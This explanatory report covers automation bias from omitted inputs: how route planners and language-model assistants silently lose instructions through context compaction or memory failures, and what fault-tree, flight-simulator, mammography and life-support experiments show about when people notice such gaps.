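# Automation bias from omitted inputs: how users detect what an automated aid leaves out

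## What an omitted input is and how a user could notice one

An automated aid is a system that monitors, advises, drafts or acts for a person who remains responsible for the result. Examples include autopilots, navigation apps, programs that rank job applicants and chatbots that sort email. People use such aids because they are usually right, and people who use them tend to check less. Psychologists call this automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied it with NASA, defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software). The user takes a mental shortcut, or heuristic, by accepting the aid's output instead of looking for and checking information themselves.

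The shortcut can go wrong in two ways. In *Automation*, her final report on the NASA work, Skitka says an omission error happens when people "fail to notice a problem because an automated aid fails to detect it", as when a driver carries on with a soft tyre because no warning light came on. A commission error happens when people follow the aid's directive or warning "at the expense of verifying it against other available information", or even when other information contradicts it. An example is a driver who follows the navigation app past a "road closed" sign.

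Omission errors and commission errors are both mistakes by the user, not by the machine or in its text. People also overlook things when they have no aid, so an overlooked problem points to automation bias only if people with the aid overlook it more often than people without it. Skitka's flight-simulator work included this comparison. Researchers can't make it for commission errors, because people without an aid have no advice to follow.

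The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs "while discounting contradictory information". The report covers both kinds of error, but this phrase suits commission errors better. When an aid is missing an input it needed, the user may see no contradictory information to discount. Mosier and Skitka's older wording, about a search that never took place, fits that situation better.

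### Where an input gets lost

An omitted input is information that an automated aid should have used but didn't, because the aid never received it, discarded it or ignored it. For example, a driver who gets seasick may tell a route planner to avoid ferries. The planner may never receive the instruction if the driver sets it on a phone but the car's built-in system computes the route from its own settings. The planner may also receive the instruction and then discard it, as when a closed road forces a new calculation and the new request goes out without the setting. Or it may keep the instruction but not act on it. The setting still reads "on", but the software treats it as a mild preference and chooses a ferry to avoid a long detour by road.

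The driver sees the same clean line on a map in all three cases, but the evidence inside the planner differs. If an instruction never arrived, the planner has no trace of it and can report the gap only if its designers made it check for the instruction and flag its absence. If the planner discarded the instruction, software could in principle detect the loss by comparing the planner's state before and after. If the planner kept the instruction but did not use it, a screen listing the planner's settings would show it as present, and the driver would be wrongly reassured.

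Saying that an aid "should have used" an input requires a judgement about relevance, because an aid loses nothing by ignoring irrelevant information. That judgement has to come from the user's instructions, the manufacturer's specification, or a profession's standards. A silent loss is an omitted input that neither the aid nor its output reports to the user.

A lost input is easy to confuse with two similar failures. If the temperature probe for a laboratory freezer's alarm comes loose, the alarm has lost an input. If the probe works but someone set the alarm limit far too high, the alarm receives the correct temperature but still fails to go off. If a language model writes the freezer's weekly report and leaves out the two hours on Tuesday when the contents warmed up, the report has a missing fact, meaning something that the source established but the text doesn't record. The technician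 gets no warning in any of these cases, but would have to check the probe in the first, the limit in the second, and the temperature log against the report in the third. One failure can also cause another, as when a loose probe silences an alarm whose limit is set correctly.

In Skitka's flight-simulator work, the aid failed to give alerts, but correct gauges stayed on the screen. A user whose aid has lost an input may have no such gauge to check, so those findings may not fully apply.

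### Language-model assistants and what they keep

A language-model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that writes replies to what a user types. It may also operate other software to read files or send email. The underlying model does not itself retain a conversation between messages, so the application sends the earlier conversation along with each new message, and the model works from that text. The amount of text the model can take into account at once is its context window. *Context windows*, a manual page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, compares it to a "working memory" and gives sizes of 200,000 or one million tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of one. Documents, results from other software and the reply itself count towards the limit.

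Long tasks run into that limit. One remedy is compaction, which replaces the older part of a conversation with a shorter summary so that the rest fits. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests that developers write their own instructions for the summary when the default one "drops something a later turn needs", so the company expects this to happen sometimes. The summary can lose a side constraint, which is a user's standing instruction on how a task may be done, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines that case with an agent that tidies an email inbox.

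Stored memory, which is separate from the context window, consists of notes about the user that the assistant saves outside the conversation and can use in later ones. An input can be missing from memory because the assistant never saved it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude by default does not save sensitive topics such as health, and it shows a notice the first time it declines to save one. Users can turn on storage of these topics. On an older version of the mobile app, however, Claude still does not save the sensitive topic and the notice does not appear, which is close to a textbook case of silent loss.

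Whether a system tells the user that it has discarded an input is often a design choice. OpenAI's reference manual for developers, as quoted in a forum thread titled *Conversations API*, has two settings for a conversation that outgrows the context window. The system can drop items from the beginning and continue, or the request can fail with an error, which is the default. An older page, Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, describes a similar choice. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, the system returns an error when the conversation and the reply together would not fit, "rather than silently truncating the context". Dropping the oldest text first is particularly risky because people tend to state their conditions at the start.

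Length errors are a nuisance, so products try to prevent them. Anthropic says that for customers on paid plans with code execution enabled, Claude automatically summarizes earlier messages as a chat nears its limit, so most of them will rarely see a length error. The company also says it preserves the full chat history for Claude to refer to. This is convenient, and Claude may recover a lost detail from the history, but users also lose an error message that would have shown them the conversation no longer fit.

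An assistant can also keep information and fail to use it. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the text in the context window grows, even when everything fits. When an assistant relies on stored memory, its search can fail to find the right note. *MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, describes a woman, Amara, who writes a postcard to her old teacher only when she is in her hometown. Asked whether she would write one from a distant resort, the assistant answers that she might, when the correct answer is no. The stored notes contained the hometown condition, but the search returned only a vaguer note about "certain visits to places". A reader who did not already know about the condition would have no reason to object, because "maybe" looks like sensible caution.

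*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) sorts such cases by whether a relevant note reached the model. If one did and the model failed to use it properly, the paper counts a utilization failure. If none did, it counts a retrieval failure, whether the system never stored the note or the search ranked it too low, although these problems have different causes and remedies. To sort the cases, the paper gives a language model the correct answer and the notes that the search returned, neither of which an ordinary user has.

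### What it takes to notice

A user can notice a lost input only if they know that the input matters. The seasick driver knows this because they gave the instruction. A loan officer reading a credit score may have no idea which records the score is based on, and so be unable to tell when one is missing.

A user also needs a sign of the loss, either in the output (a ferry on the map) or from the aid (an error message, a blank field, a list of the inputs it used). Assistants vary in how much they show. In Claude's settings, Anthropic lists everything the assistant remembers about a user, by topic, for the user to read and correct. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that may omit details and a list of sources under a reply that may not show every factor behind it. For compaction through its developer interface, OpenAI returns a compressed item that is "opaque and not intended to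 be human-interpretable", so a developer cannot read it to check whether an instruction survived. Even a complete list of an assistant's memories doesn't show which of them it used for a given answer.

The user also needs a reason to compare the output with what they know. This is perhaps the hardest need to meet, because comparing takes time, and the aid was meant to save it. Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors: people may never look at the other information, or they may see it and give it less weight than the aid's advice. A reminder to look would address only the first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs, so that they would at least know when a comparison is worthwhile. Experience with the aid is a poor substitute for this help, as simple arithmetic shows.

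### The route with no ferry

Suppose the route planner loses the instruction to avoid ferries in 10% of trips, and obeys it whenever it has it. Suppose also that 80% of the routes it would choose by default have no ferry anyway. Out of 1,000 trips:

| | Route without ferry | Route with ferry | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction used | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Instruction lost | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All trips | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

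Before looking at the map, the driver should put the probability of a loss at 10%. The driver then looks and sees no ferry. Of the 980 trips that look like this, 80 involve a lost instruction:

P(lost | no ferry) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 8%

The check lowers the probability from 10% to about 8%. A plausible output is almost no evidence that the planner used the instruction, because the output would probably have looked the same without it.

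This result depends heavily on the 80% of default routes that avoid the water anyway. If the driver were on a group of islands where only 5% did, a ferry-free route would lower the probability that the instruction was lost to about half a percent. The less often an aid would satisfy an instruction by accident, the better evidence a compliant output is that the aid received it. Unfortunately, many safety instructions would usually be satisfied by accident because they forbid something that seldom comes up, and their loss becomes visible only when it does. A driver can still look at the map before setting off, but with an agent that acts by itself, the first visible sign may be the damage.

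Repeated use makes the problem worse. If losses on different trips are independent, a driver who makes ten trips has a 65% chance of at least one lost instruction (1 − 0.9¹⁰) but only an 18% chance of having seen a ferry (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Most drivers will see no ferry and conclude that the setting works.

With the same numbers, a reliable notice on the map would help more than persuading every driver to look at it. Suppose every driver knows the ferry matters and half of them look at the map. The map reveals the loss in 20% of cases, so drivers catch 10% of losses. Persuading every driver to look would raise that to 20% at most. If the map instead carried a reliable notice whenever the instruction had dropped out, drivers would catch 50% of losses, even if only half of them still looked.

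### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well a reviewer finds flawed outputs. The detection rate is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags. The reviewer may be a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to check another system's output for errors.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate mean little on their own. A reviewer can get a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything, or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. A driver who objects to every route with a ferry on it detects 20% of the lost instructions, with a false-alarm rate of zero. Somebody who flags one route in five at random also detects 20%, but wrongly flags 20% of the sound routes. Their detection rates are identical, but only the driver's objections help distinguish routes with a lost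 instruction from sound ones.

The detection rate and false-alarm rate don't show how common flaws are. Suppose a reviewer has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In an experiment where half of the cases are flawed, nine out of ten flags are correct. In a workplace where one case in a hundred is flawed, 1,000 cases produce 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. People who have to follow up every flag may well stop reading them.

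## The fault tree with missing branches

People also overlook missing information when no machine is involved. One early demonstration used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts a system's possible failures into branches, and each branch into more specific causes. Engineers use these trees to estimate how often a complicated system will fail, and the estimate is only as good as the list of branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) varied the structure of a tree for a car that won't start to see how people's estimates changed.

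### A car that won't start

The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief. These branches listed specific causes, such as lights left on or too little fuel. A seventh branch, "all other problems", had nothing under it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main results. The three psychologists showed the full tree to 93 college students and gave two smaller groups a pruned tree with three of the named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would account for.

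Students who saw the full tree gave the starting system, ignition system and mischief a combined 39%, and "all other problems" 7.8%. If students whose tree lacked those three branches had allowed for them, they would have added the 39% to "all other problems", the only place left for it. That category would then have received 46.8%, but they gave it 14%.

| Average share of starting failures (%) | Full tree (93 students) | No starting, ignition or mischief branch (29) | No battery, fuel or engine branch (26) |
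|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| All other problems, allowing for the missing branches | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

The students' estimates were close to what total neglect of the missing branches would produce. If the students with the first pruned tree had forgotten that cars have starting and ignition systems, and had scaled up the remaining shares until they summed to 100%, they would have given "all other problems" 7.8 / (26.4 + 19.3 + 7.6 + 7.8), or 12.8%. The actual figure was barely higher. For the second pruned tree, total neglect would give 16.7%, and the students gave 22.7%.

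Flat batteries are a familiar problem, and students who saw the full tree blamed the battery more than anything else. Yet students whose tree had no battery branch attributed less than a quarter of all failures to causes not shown, even though the instructions said that the categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and there was a blank line for the missing causes.

In a second study, Slovic and colleagues got the same result. They also found that people with a pruned tree judged the car less likely to have starting failures of any kind.

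### What the mechanics did

The psychologists repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6%. Another 16 saw the tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches and gave "all other problems" 21.5%, when they should have given it 44.1%.

Slovic and colleagues concluded that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the gap as lay people, which seems a little harsh. Ignoring the gap completely would have produced an estimate of 9.7%. The mechanics' average was about a third of the way from there to the correct figure, while the average for students with the same tree was about 4% of the way. The groups were small, though, and a few mechanics may have noticed the gap while many did not.

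A later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, supports the milder reading. In its first experiment, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not fully adjust for the missing branches. So knowledge helps, but even a mechanic who repairs ignition systems has to think of them when the fault tree leaves them out.

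### Why "all other problems" stayed small

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three of the explanations psychologists have proposed for the result: availability, credibility and ambiguity.

Availability is the tendency to judge something likely when examples of it come easily to mind. On this account, the students gave the ignition system too little weight because nothing on the page made them think of it. Slovic and colleagues favour this explanation, which they sum up as "out of sight, out of mind", and they describe a similar pattern in judgements about causes of death. Diabetes killed about 39,000 Americans a year, roughly twice as many as homicide. In the issues researchers sampled over a year, one local newspaper reported 278 homicide deaths and none from diabetes, and another reported 208 and one. When students and members of a civic organisation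 estimated the annual tolls, their figure for homicide was nearly four times that for diabetes. The newspapers may not have caused the mistake, since editors may print what readers already care about. But a reader who relied on them would not have noticed that diabetes deaths were missing.

The credibility explanation is that the students may have reasoned sensibly from a misleading document. The instructions described the branches on the page as "major deficiencies", even when the researchers had removed the battery, so a student who believed them could reasonably conclude that anything left out was minor. Russo and Kolzow tested this by varying the credibility of a cover story. If trust in the diagram explains the small share given to "all other problems", people with a less credible story should give that category more. The mechanics' answers are some evidence against credibility as the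 whole explanation, because the mechanics had years of experience to weigh against the researchers' word and still gave the category only half of what they should have.

The third explanation, ambiguity, is that people do think of the missing causes but file them under another branch. A faulty spark plug belongs to the ignition system, but someone whose tree has no ignition branch might count it under "other engine problems". If many students had done this, that branch should have grown much more than the others. But all three surviving branches of the first pruned tree grew by a similar factor, between 1.5 and 1.6, which looks more like students scaling up every branch than refiling causes. In the second pruned tree, however, the ignition share more than doubled while mischief grew by less than half, so some students may well have counted a flat battery as an ignition problem.

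Ambiguity explains the finding about overall reliability less well. Moving a cause from one branch to another does not change how often cars fail to start, yet people who saw a pruned tree thought cars failed less often. Availability and credibility could each produce that result.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the missing causes never came to mind, a checklist or prompt should help. If people trusted the diagram too much, they need to know how it was compiled and what was left out.

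Even prompting people to think of missing causes might backfire. Availability could work through what people recall or through how easy recall feels, the two possibilities in the title of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*. Suppose a student tries to list ten missing causes and gets stuck after four. If the student goes by the causes recalled, those four should raise the estimate for "all other problems", but if the student goes by how hard the search felt, getting stuck could suggest that the diagram was nearly complete.

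The supposedly correct answer, 46.8%, comes from other students' estimates, and nobody checked it against repair records. If showing a branch inflates its share, the students with the full tree may have overestimated ignition trouble and mischief, and the true figure for everything else could lie between 14% and 46.8%. The mechanics with the full tree blamed mischief for only 2.5% of failures, half the students' figure. The experiment shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which branches they see, but it doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

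### When people notice a gap

Consumer researchers call this insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect." Product descriptions give shoppers some facts and leave out others, and unlike the fault tree, they rarely have a line for everything else. Even a short description can seem sufficient when it is the only one a shopper sees.

Comparison makes gaps easier to spot. If one vacuum cleaner's label lists its noise level and the label beside it doesn't, a shopper can see what is missing. In the fault-tree experiment, each group saw only one tree, so students couldn't find the missing branches by comparing a pruned tree with the full one.

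People who notice a gap must also decide what it means. When a seller chooses to withhold a figure, game theory implies that buyers should treat the gap as bad news. Suppose the batteries of five laptops last 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 hours. Each maker knows its own figure and can publish it at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. If buyers assume that a laptop without a figure lasts the average of 6 hours, the makers of the 8-hour and 10-hour laptops gain by publishing. The remaining three average 4 hours, so the maker of the 6-hour laptop publishes too. The last two average 3 hours, so the maker of the 4-hour laptop also publishes, and only the worst laptop has no figure.

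Real buyers don't seem to reason this way. Harvard Business Review's *Missing Product Information Doesn't Bother Consumers as Much as It Should* describes experiments in which people were much too forgiving when sellers deliberately withheld information. Even people who notice the omission may not suspect the seller of hiding something unless the nondisclosure is "strongly flagged". The caveat in the fault-tree instructions was much weaker. Participants were told that something was probably missing, but not what it was or how much it mattered.

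The laptop argument works only because the makers choose to withhold information. The students had no such reason to assume the worst about a branch the experimenters had cut, and neither does a driver whose route planner has lost a setting. The driver should conclude that the route is less certain than it looks, but that conclusion is vaguer and probably easier to ignore.

### Gaps without a machine

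These experiments show why studies of automation bias need a comparison group without the aid. A nurse who fails to notice that a drug is missing from a computer-generated summary might have missed the same omission in a colleague's handwritten note.

The students had an advantage over most users of automated aids because they had to write a number on a line labelled "all other problems", which made them consider whether the list was complete. A driver using a route planner, for example, does not have to estimate the chance that it has ignored something.

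People also can't rely on a feeling of doubt to tell them when to look for a gap. In one experiment that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they put those odds at 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. Experts can be overconfident too. Seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed, and each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it.

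The psychologists knew which branches were missing because they had removed them, but engineers who draw a fault tree for a new system have no complete version to compare it with. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which had five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core. A single fire damaged all five because the electrical cables that controlled the plant's safety systems ran too close together. A fault tree that treated the five systems as independent would have made losing all of them look extremely unlikely.

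## Pilots and mammogram readers whose aid fails to flag a problem

The students who overlooked the missing branches of a fault tree had no automated aid. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared students with and without an aid on a simulated flight. The problems that the aid missed were always visible to both groups.

### Eighty students and a hundred events

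Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer, a little over an hour in all. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map, or when the needle on any of four gauges entered a red zone. If a student didn't respond to a gauge within ten seconds, the needle went back to normal.

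Half of the students had an automated aid that displayed a message when something needed a response, along with the action to take. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, gave no message for six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the map and gauges were always right. Skitka's report to NASA gives the results:

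| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the 6 with no message | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Both groups had the same gauges and map in front of them for the six events without a message. Students without the aid missed almost none of them, so the events weren't hard to see. The scoring was lenient, since any button press counted as noticing, but it was equally lenient for both groups. (The report's discussion says that students with the aid responded to 65% of these events, although its own average implies 59%. The 65% may be a mix-up with the rate of commission errors.)

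Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the gap between the groups as a reason for concern about modern cockpit design. The published paper's abstract also says that the students without the aid "out-performed" the others. They did so on the events where the aid failed, but the students with the aid did better over all 100 events.

Based on these averages, the aid would do more harm than good if it failed on more than about one event in five. On the 88 events it handled correctly, users gave about 11 more correct responses with it than without it, or 0.13 per event. On the other 12, they gave about six fewer, or 0.52 per event. The one-in-five estimate assumes that users wouldn't become more careful as failures became more common, and that all mistakes are equally serious. The second assumption is unrealistic in a cockpit, where one missed warning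 can matter more than a hundred routine ones.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain the events they missed. There is also little sign that they made good use of the attention they saved, because their joystick tracking was no better than the other group's and they reported just as much effort.

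Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events. But they reported this feeling after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

### A second person and a warning

Airliners have two pilots partly so that one can catch what the other misses. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka's group had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, all with the aid. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of the six events that the aid failed to report, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, they would both miss an event less than 10% of the time. Yet the pairs did no better than the students flying alone.

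The test was a little unfair to the pairs, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot had to work through 75 multiplication problems, though these stood in for the other duties that real co-pilots have. Two people who rely on the same aid also tend to look away at the same time, so their mistakes are not independent.

The researchers also tried three kinds of training. They told some students that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. They taught the rest about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them, including by watching the gauges when the aid gave no message. The students taught about errors averaged 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could check. Telling students that they must check made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the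 word "Verify" beside every instruction.

None of the training reduced omission errors, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same pattern in the published version of the experiment. With only 32 crews in each training group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Another plausible reason for the difference is that the user learns from even a wrong instruction when to check and which gauge to look at, but has to remember to check without any cue when the aid gives no message. The "Verify" prompt could not help with these events because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction.

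This makes it hard to deal with omitted inputs by adding a reminder to the aid's output, because the reminder appears when there is something to check and the danger arises when nothing appears.

### Pilots who remembered what wasn't there

*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. Like the students, who had only two practice runs, the pilots made both omission and commission errors in simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed.

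Mosier and colleagues found that some of the pilots, when explaining their decisions, "remembered" cues they would have expected but that had not been present. For example, a pilot who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning might sincerely report that the engine temperature had also been high.

So an investigator could establish what a display showed from a recording of it, but not by asking the person who was looking at it. The false memory also makes it harder to learn from the mistake, because a pilot who remembers two signs of a fire will think they checked the warning.

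Mosier and colleagues also tested whether making pilots accountable for their performance would help. It had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues likewise singled out people who "perceived themselves as accountable".

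An airline might not get the same benefit by persuading its pilots to feel accountable. The researchers noticed the pattern among the pilots only after the experiment, and it may be that careful pilots both feel accountable and check more. The experiment suggests that employers shouldn't expect much from making staff sign for an aid's output.

### Mammograms without a prompt

Medical images are more ambiguous than the flight task, in which a needle was either in the red zone or not. In breast screening, specialists called readers examine X-ray images (mammograms) and decide whether to recall a woman for more tests. Computer-aided detection software places prompts on areas that might contain cancer. Its makers intended it to draw attention to areas a reader might overlook, and left the reader to judge whether those areas looked cancerous.

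Earlier research had found that, on average, software that flags possible problems on mammograms either helped readers or made no difference. Drawing on their own studies in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues report that this average hid opposite effects. The software sometimes reduced mistakes and sometimes increased them, depending on the reader and the case.

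A missing prompt can cause a reader to miss a cancer in several ways. The reader may search the image less thoroughly because the software has already searched it. The reader may decide to recall a woman and then change their mind because there is no prompt, although the software's instructions prohibited this. Or the reader may start requiring stronger signs of cancer before recalling anyone without a prompt. This last change is the hardest to detect, because the reader breaks no rule and may not notice that their standard has changed.

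Readers could also do worse with the software on cancers it had marked correctly. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when a correct prompt sits among many obviously false ones, the reader may dismiss them all. Making software more sensitive, so that it misses fewer cancers, usually adds false prompts. Readers have to explain each one, which leaves less time to search the rest of the image.

Some of these effects occurred even though readers said they mistrusted the software. When cancers were difficult to detect, readers seemed to rely on it because they had little other evidence.

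### Whether to call it over-reliance

Alberdi and colleagues object to calling all of this "over-reliance" or "complacency", because these words suggest that the user has been careless and so lead designers to prescribe more training. They cite the psychologist Neville Moray, who argued that the fault often lies in the aid, and Wickens and Dixon, who argued that people may knowingly depend on an imperfect aid to save effort for other work.

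An invented example shows why the objection is strong. Suppose 1,000 women each have a faint spot on their mammogram, and 50 of the spots are cancers. The screening centre recalls any woman whose chance of cancer is at least 3%. Without software, a reader who puts each woman's chance at 5% recalls all 1,000, including the 50 with cancer.

Now suppose that the software puts a prompt on 80% of cancers and 20% of harmless spots:

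| | Cancer | No cancer | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| No prompt | 10 | 760 | 1.3% |

The reader follows the centre's rule and recalls only the 230 women with a prompt. As a result, the reader sends home ten women with cancer who would have been recalled by the same reader without the software. The aid caused these errors, but the reader gave the missing prompt the correct weight as evidence. In return, the centre avoids 770 recalls and may be able to use that capacity to find cancers elsewhere.

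The result changes if the software is worse at detecting faint cancers. Suppose it marks 80% of cancers in general but only 30% of cancers as faint as these. Then 35 of the 795 women without a prompt have cancer, or 4.4%, and the reader should still recall them all. A reader who relies on the general figure will send those 35 women home. That mistake can fairly be called "over-reliance", although the reader may never have had the 30% figure needed to avoid it.

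So the objection is right about some of the errors. Whether a reader's response to a missing prompt shows too much reliance on the software depends on how well the software detects that kind of cancer. Makers could help by publishing separate detection rates for difficult cases, where readers most want help and an overall rate is least useful.

The objection is less convincing for the flight task. The students knew that the gauges were always right, so a student who saw a needle in the red zone had no reason to doubt it. Students without the aid did the tracking just as well while watching the gauges, and looking less often didn't improve anything else that the researchers measured. It may still have been understandable, since the students with the aid missed fewer than three events in over an hour of flying and would have gained little from constant watching.

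Researchers still disagree about what automation bias is. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a "cognitive heuristic account" from an "overtrust account". The first, which treats the bias as a mental shortcut, more easily explains why the students who underestimated the aid still missed events.

### Looking without taking it in

The flight task shows that people missed events, but not where they were looking at the time. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) partly solved this problem. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something went wrong, an alarm came on and an automated aid named the fault. Students could check the diagnosis against readings such as tank levels and gas flows, but each reading stayed hidden until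 they clicked on it, so the computer recorded every reading they opened.

The first experiment had 56 students, 14 of whom worked without the aid. The other 42 used one of three versions, which differed in how much of the repair they automated. All the students trained for several hours and passed a test. The researchers warned those with the aid to check its diagnoses. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

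Only seven of the 18 had failed to open all the readings they needed. The other 11 had opened them all, including those that contradicted the aid, and followed it anyway.

In the study by Manzey and colleagues, the timing suggested that these students had missed the contradiction rather than noticed it and decided to trust the aid. Students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who accepted it spent no longer than usual.

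In a second experiment, with 88 new students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what they had seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

| What the student did | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report correctly what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

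Three of the four students who couldn't report the readings said the nitrogen flow was normal. A normal flow would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. The one student who reported the contradiction couldn't give a clear reason for following the aid.

A generally poor memory doesn't explain the result, because only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had similar trouble recalling the readings. A false memory is harder to rule out. The students may have seen the low nitrogen flow and then misremembered it as normal, much as the pilots remembered cues that had not been there. The normal viewing times in the first experiment suggest a failure of attention during viewing, but the numbers are small.

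Manzey and colleagues also describe a study in which pilots looked at the display showing which mode their flight computer was in, but still acted as if it were in a different one. Eye tracking can therefore overstate how much a person has checked.

The life-support experiments concern commission errors. The alarm alerted students to a problem, and the diagnosis suggested which readings to open. A user whose aid gives no warning gets neither form of help, so failure to look probably accounts for a larger share of omission errors than these counts suggest. Discounting may also be more common elsewhere, because the readings in the simulation plainly contradicted the aid, while a faint spot on a mammogram is easier to explain away.

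### A remedy for each mechanism

People who don't check need a reason to check that doesn't depend on the aid. One option is a fixed routine, such as reading every gauge at set times. Another is to make checking easier. In the first life-support experiment, students opened 98% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis took two readings to check. They completed 91% of the necessary steps for the most complicated faults, which also required them to intervene in the system and watch the effect. On these faults, students with the most automated version of the aid skipped the most steps, mainly the interventions.

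Seeing the aid fail helped more. In the second experiment, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. When it failed again at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail. The early failure also lowered students' trust, which recovered slowly as the aid gave more correct diagnoses. But they kept checking almost everything, even as their trust returned.

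This is encouraging for training, but the students could find out that the aid had been wrong, because a warning light stayed red if they ordered the wrong repair. But in the flight task, a needle that a student had missed went back to normal after ten seconds. Silent losses leave just as little trace, so a trainer would have to stage an omission and then point it out.

Breast-screening centres could ask readers to record a decision before they see any prompts. This should discourage readers from skipping the search, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that the extra step could add to the time pressure and make the search worse. Recording a decision first also does little about readers who now require stronger evidence before recalling a woman. They know the prompts are coming, so they can record "no recall" for a doubtful case and wait to see whether the software marks it.

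Someone who sees the contradictory evidence but discounts it needs to know how reliable the aid is compared with that evidence, preferably for the kind of case at hand. They also need a rule for what to do when the two conflict, such as asking a colleague who hasn't seen the aid's answer. The researchers had already told the flight students that the gauges were always right, but this evidently wasn't enough, which suggests that discounting was not their main problem.

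People who look at information without taking it in are hard to help because they seem to be doing everything right. In the first life-support experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis would have passed an audit of their mouse clicks. A better check would require users to use the information, such as by typing in the nitrogen flow or saying what it should be if the aid is right. Neither life-support experiment tested such a check. It would also take time, so it makes most sense for the few readings that could overturn a decision.

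### How large an effect to expect

The size of the effect varies widely, even between similar experiments. In the flight task, each student had six opportunities to make the error, and the table shows the average share on which they made it. In the life-support experiments, each student had only one opportunity, so the table shows the share of students who followed the wrong diagnosis.

| Experiment | Type of error | Error rate with the aid |
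|---|---|---|
| Flight task, students alone | Omission | 41% |
| Flight task, students alone | Commission | 65% |
| Flight task, follow-up with and without a partner | Omission | 31% |
| Flight task, follow-up with and without a partner | Commission | 54% |
| Life support, first experiment | Commission | 43% |
| Life support, second experiment, no earlier failure | Commission | 20% |
| Life support, second experiment, after an earlier failure | Commission | 5% |

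Part of the drop between the two life-support experiments could be chance. The second experiment used only the most automated version of the aid. In the first experiment, the error rate with that version was 36%, but that was only five of 14 students. Manzey and colleagues also cite two earlier studies with a similar life-support task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis.

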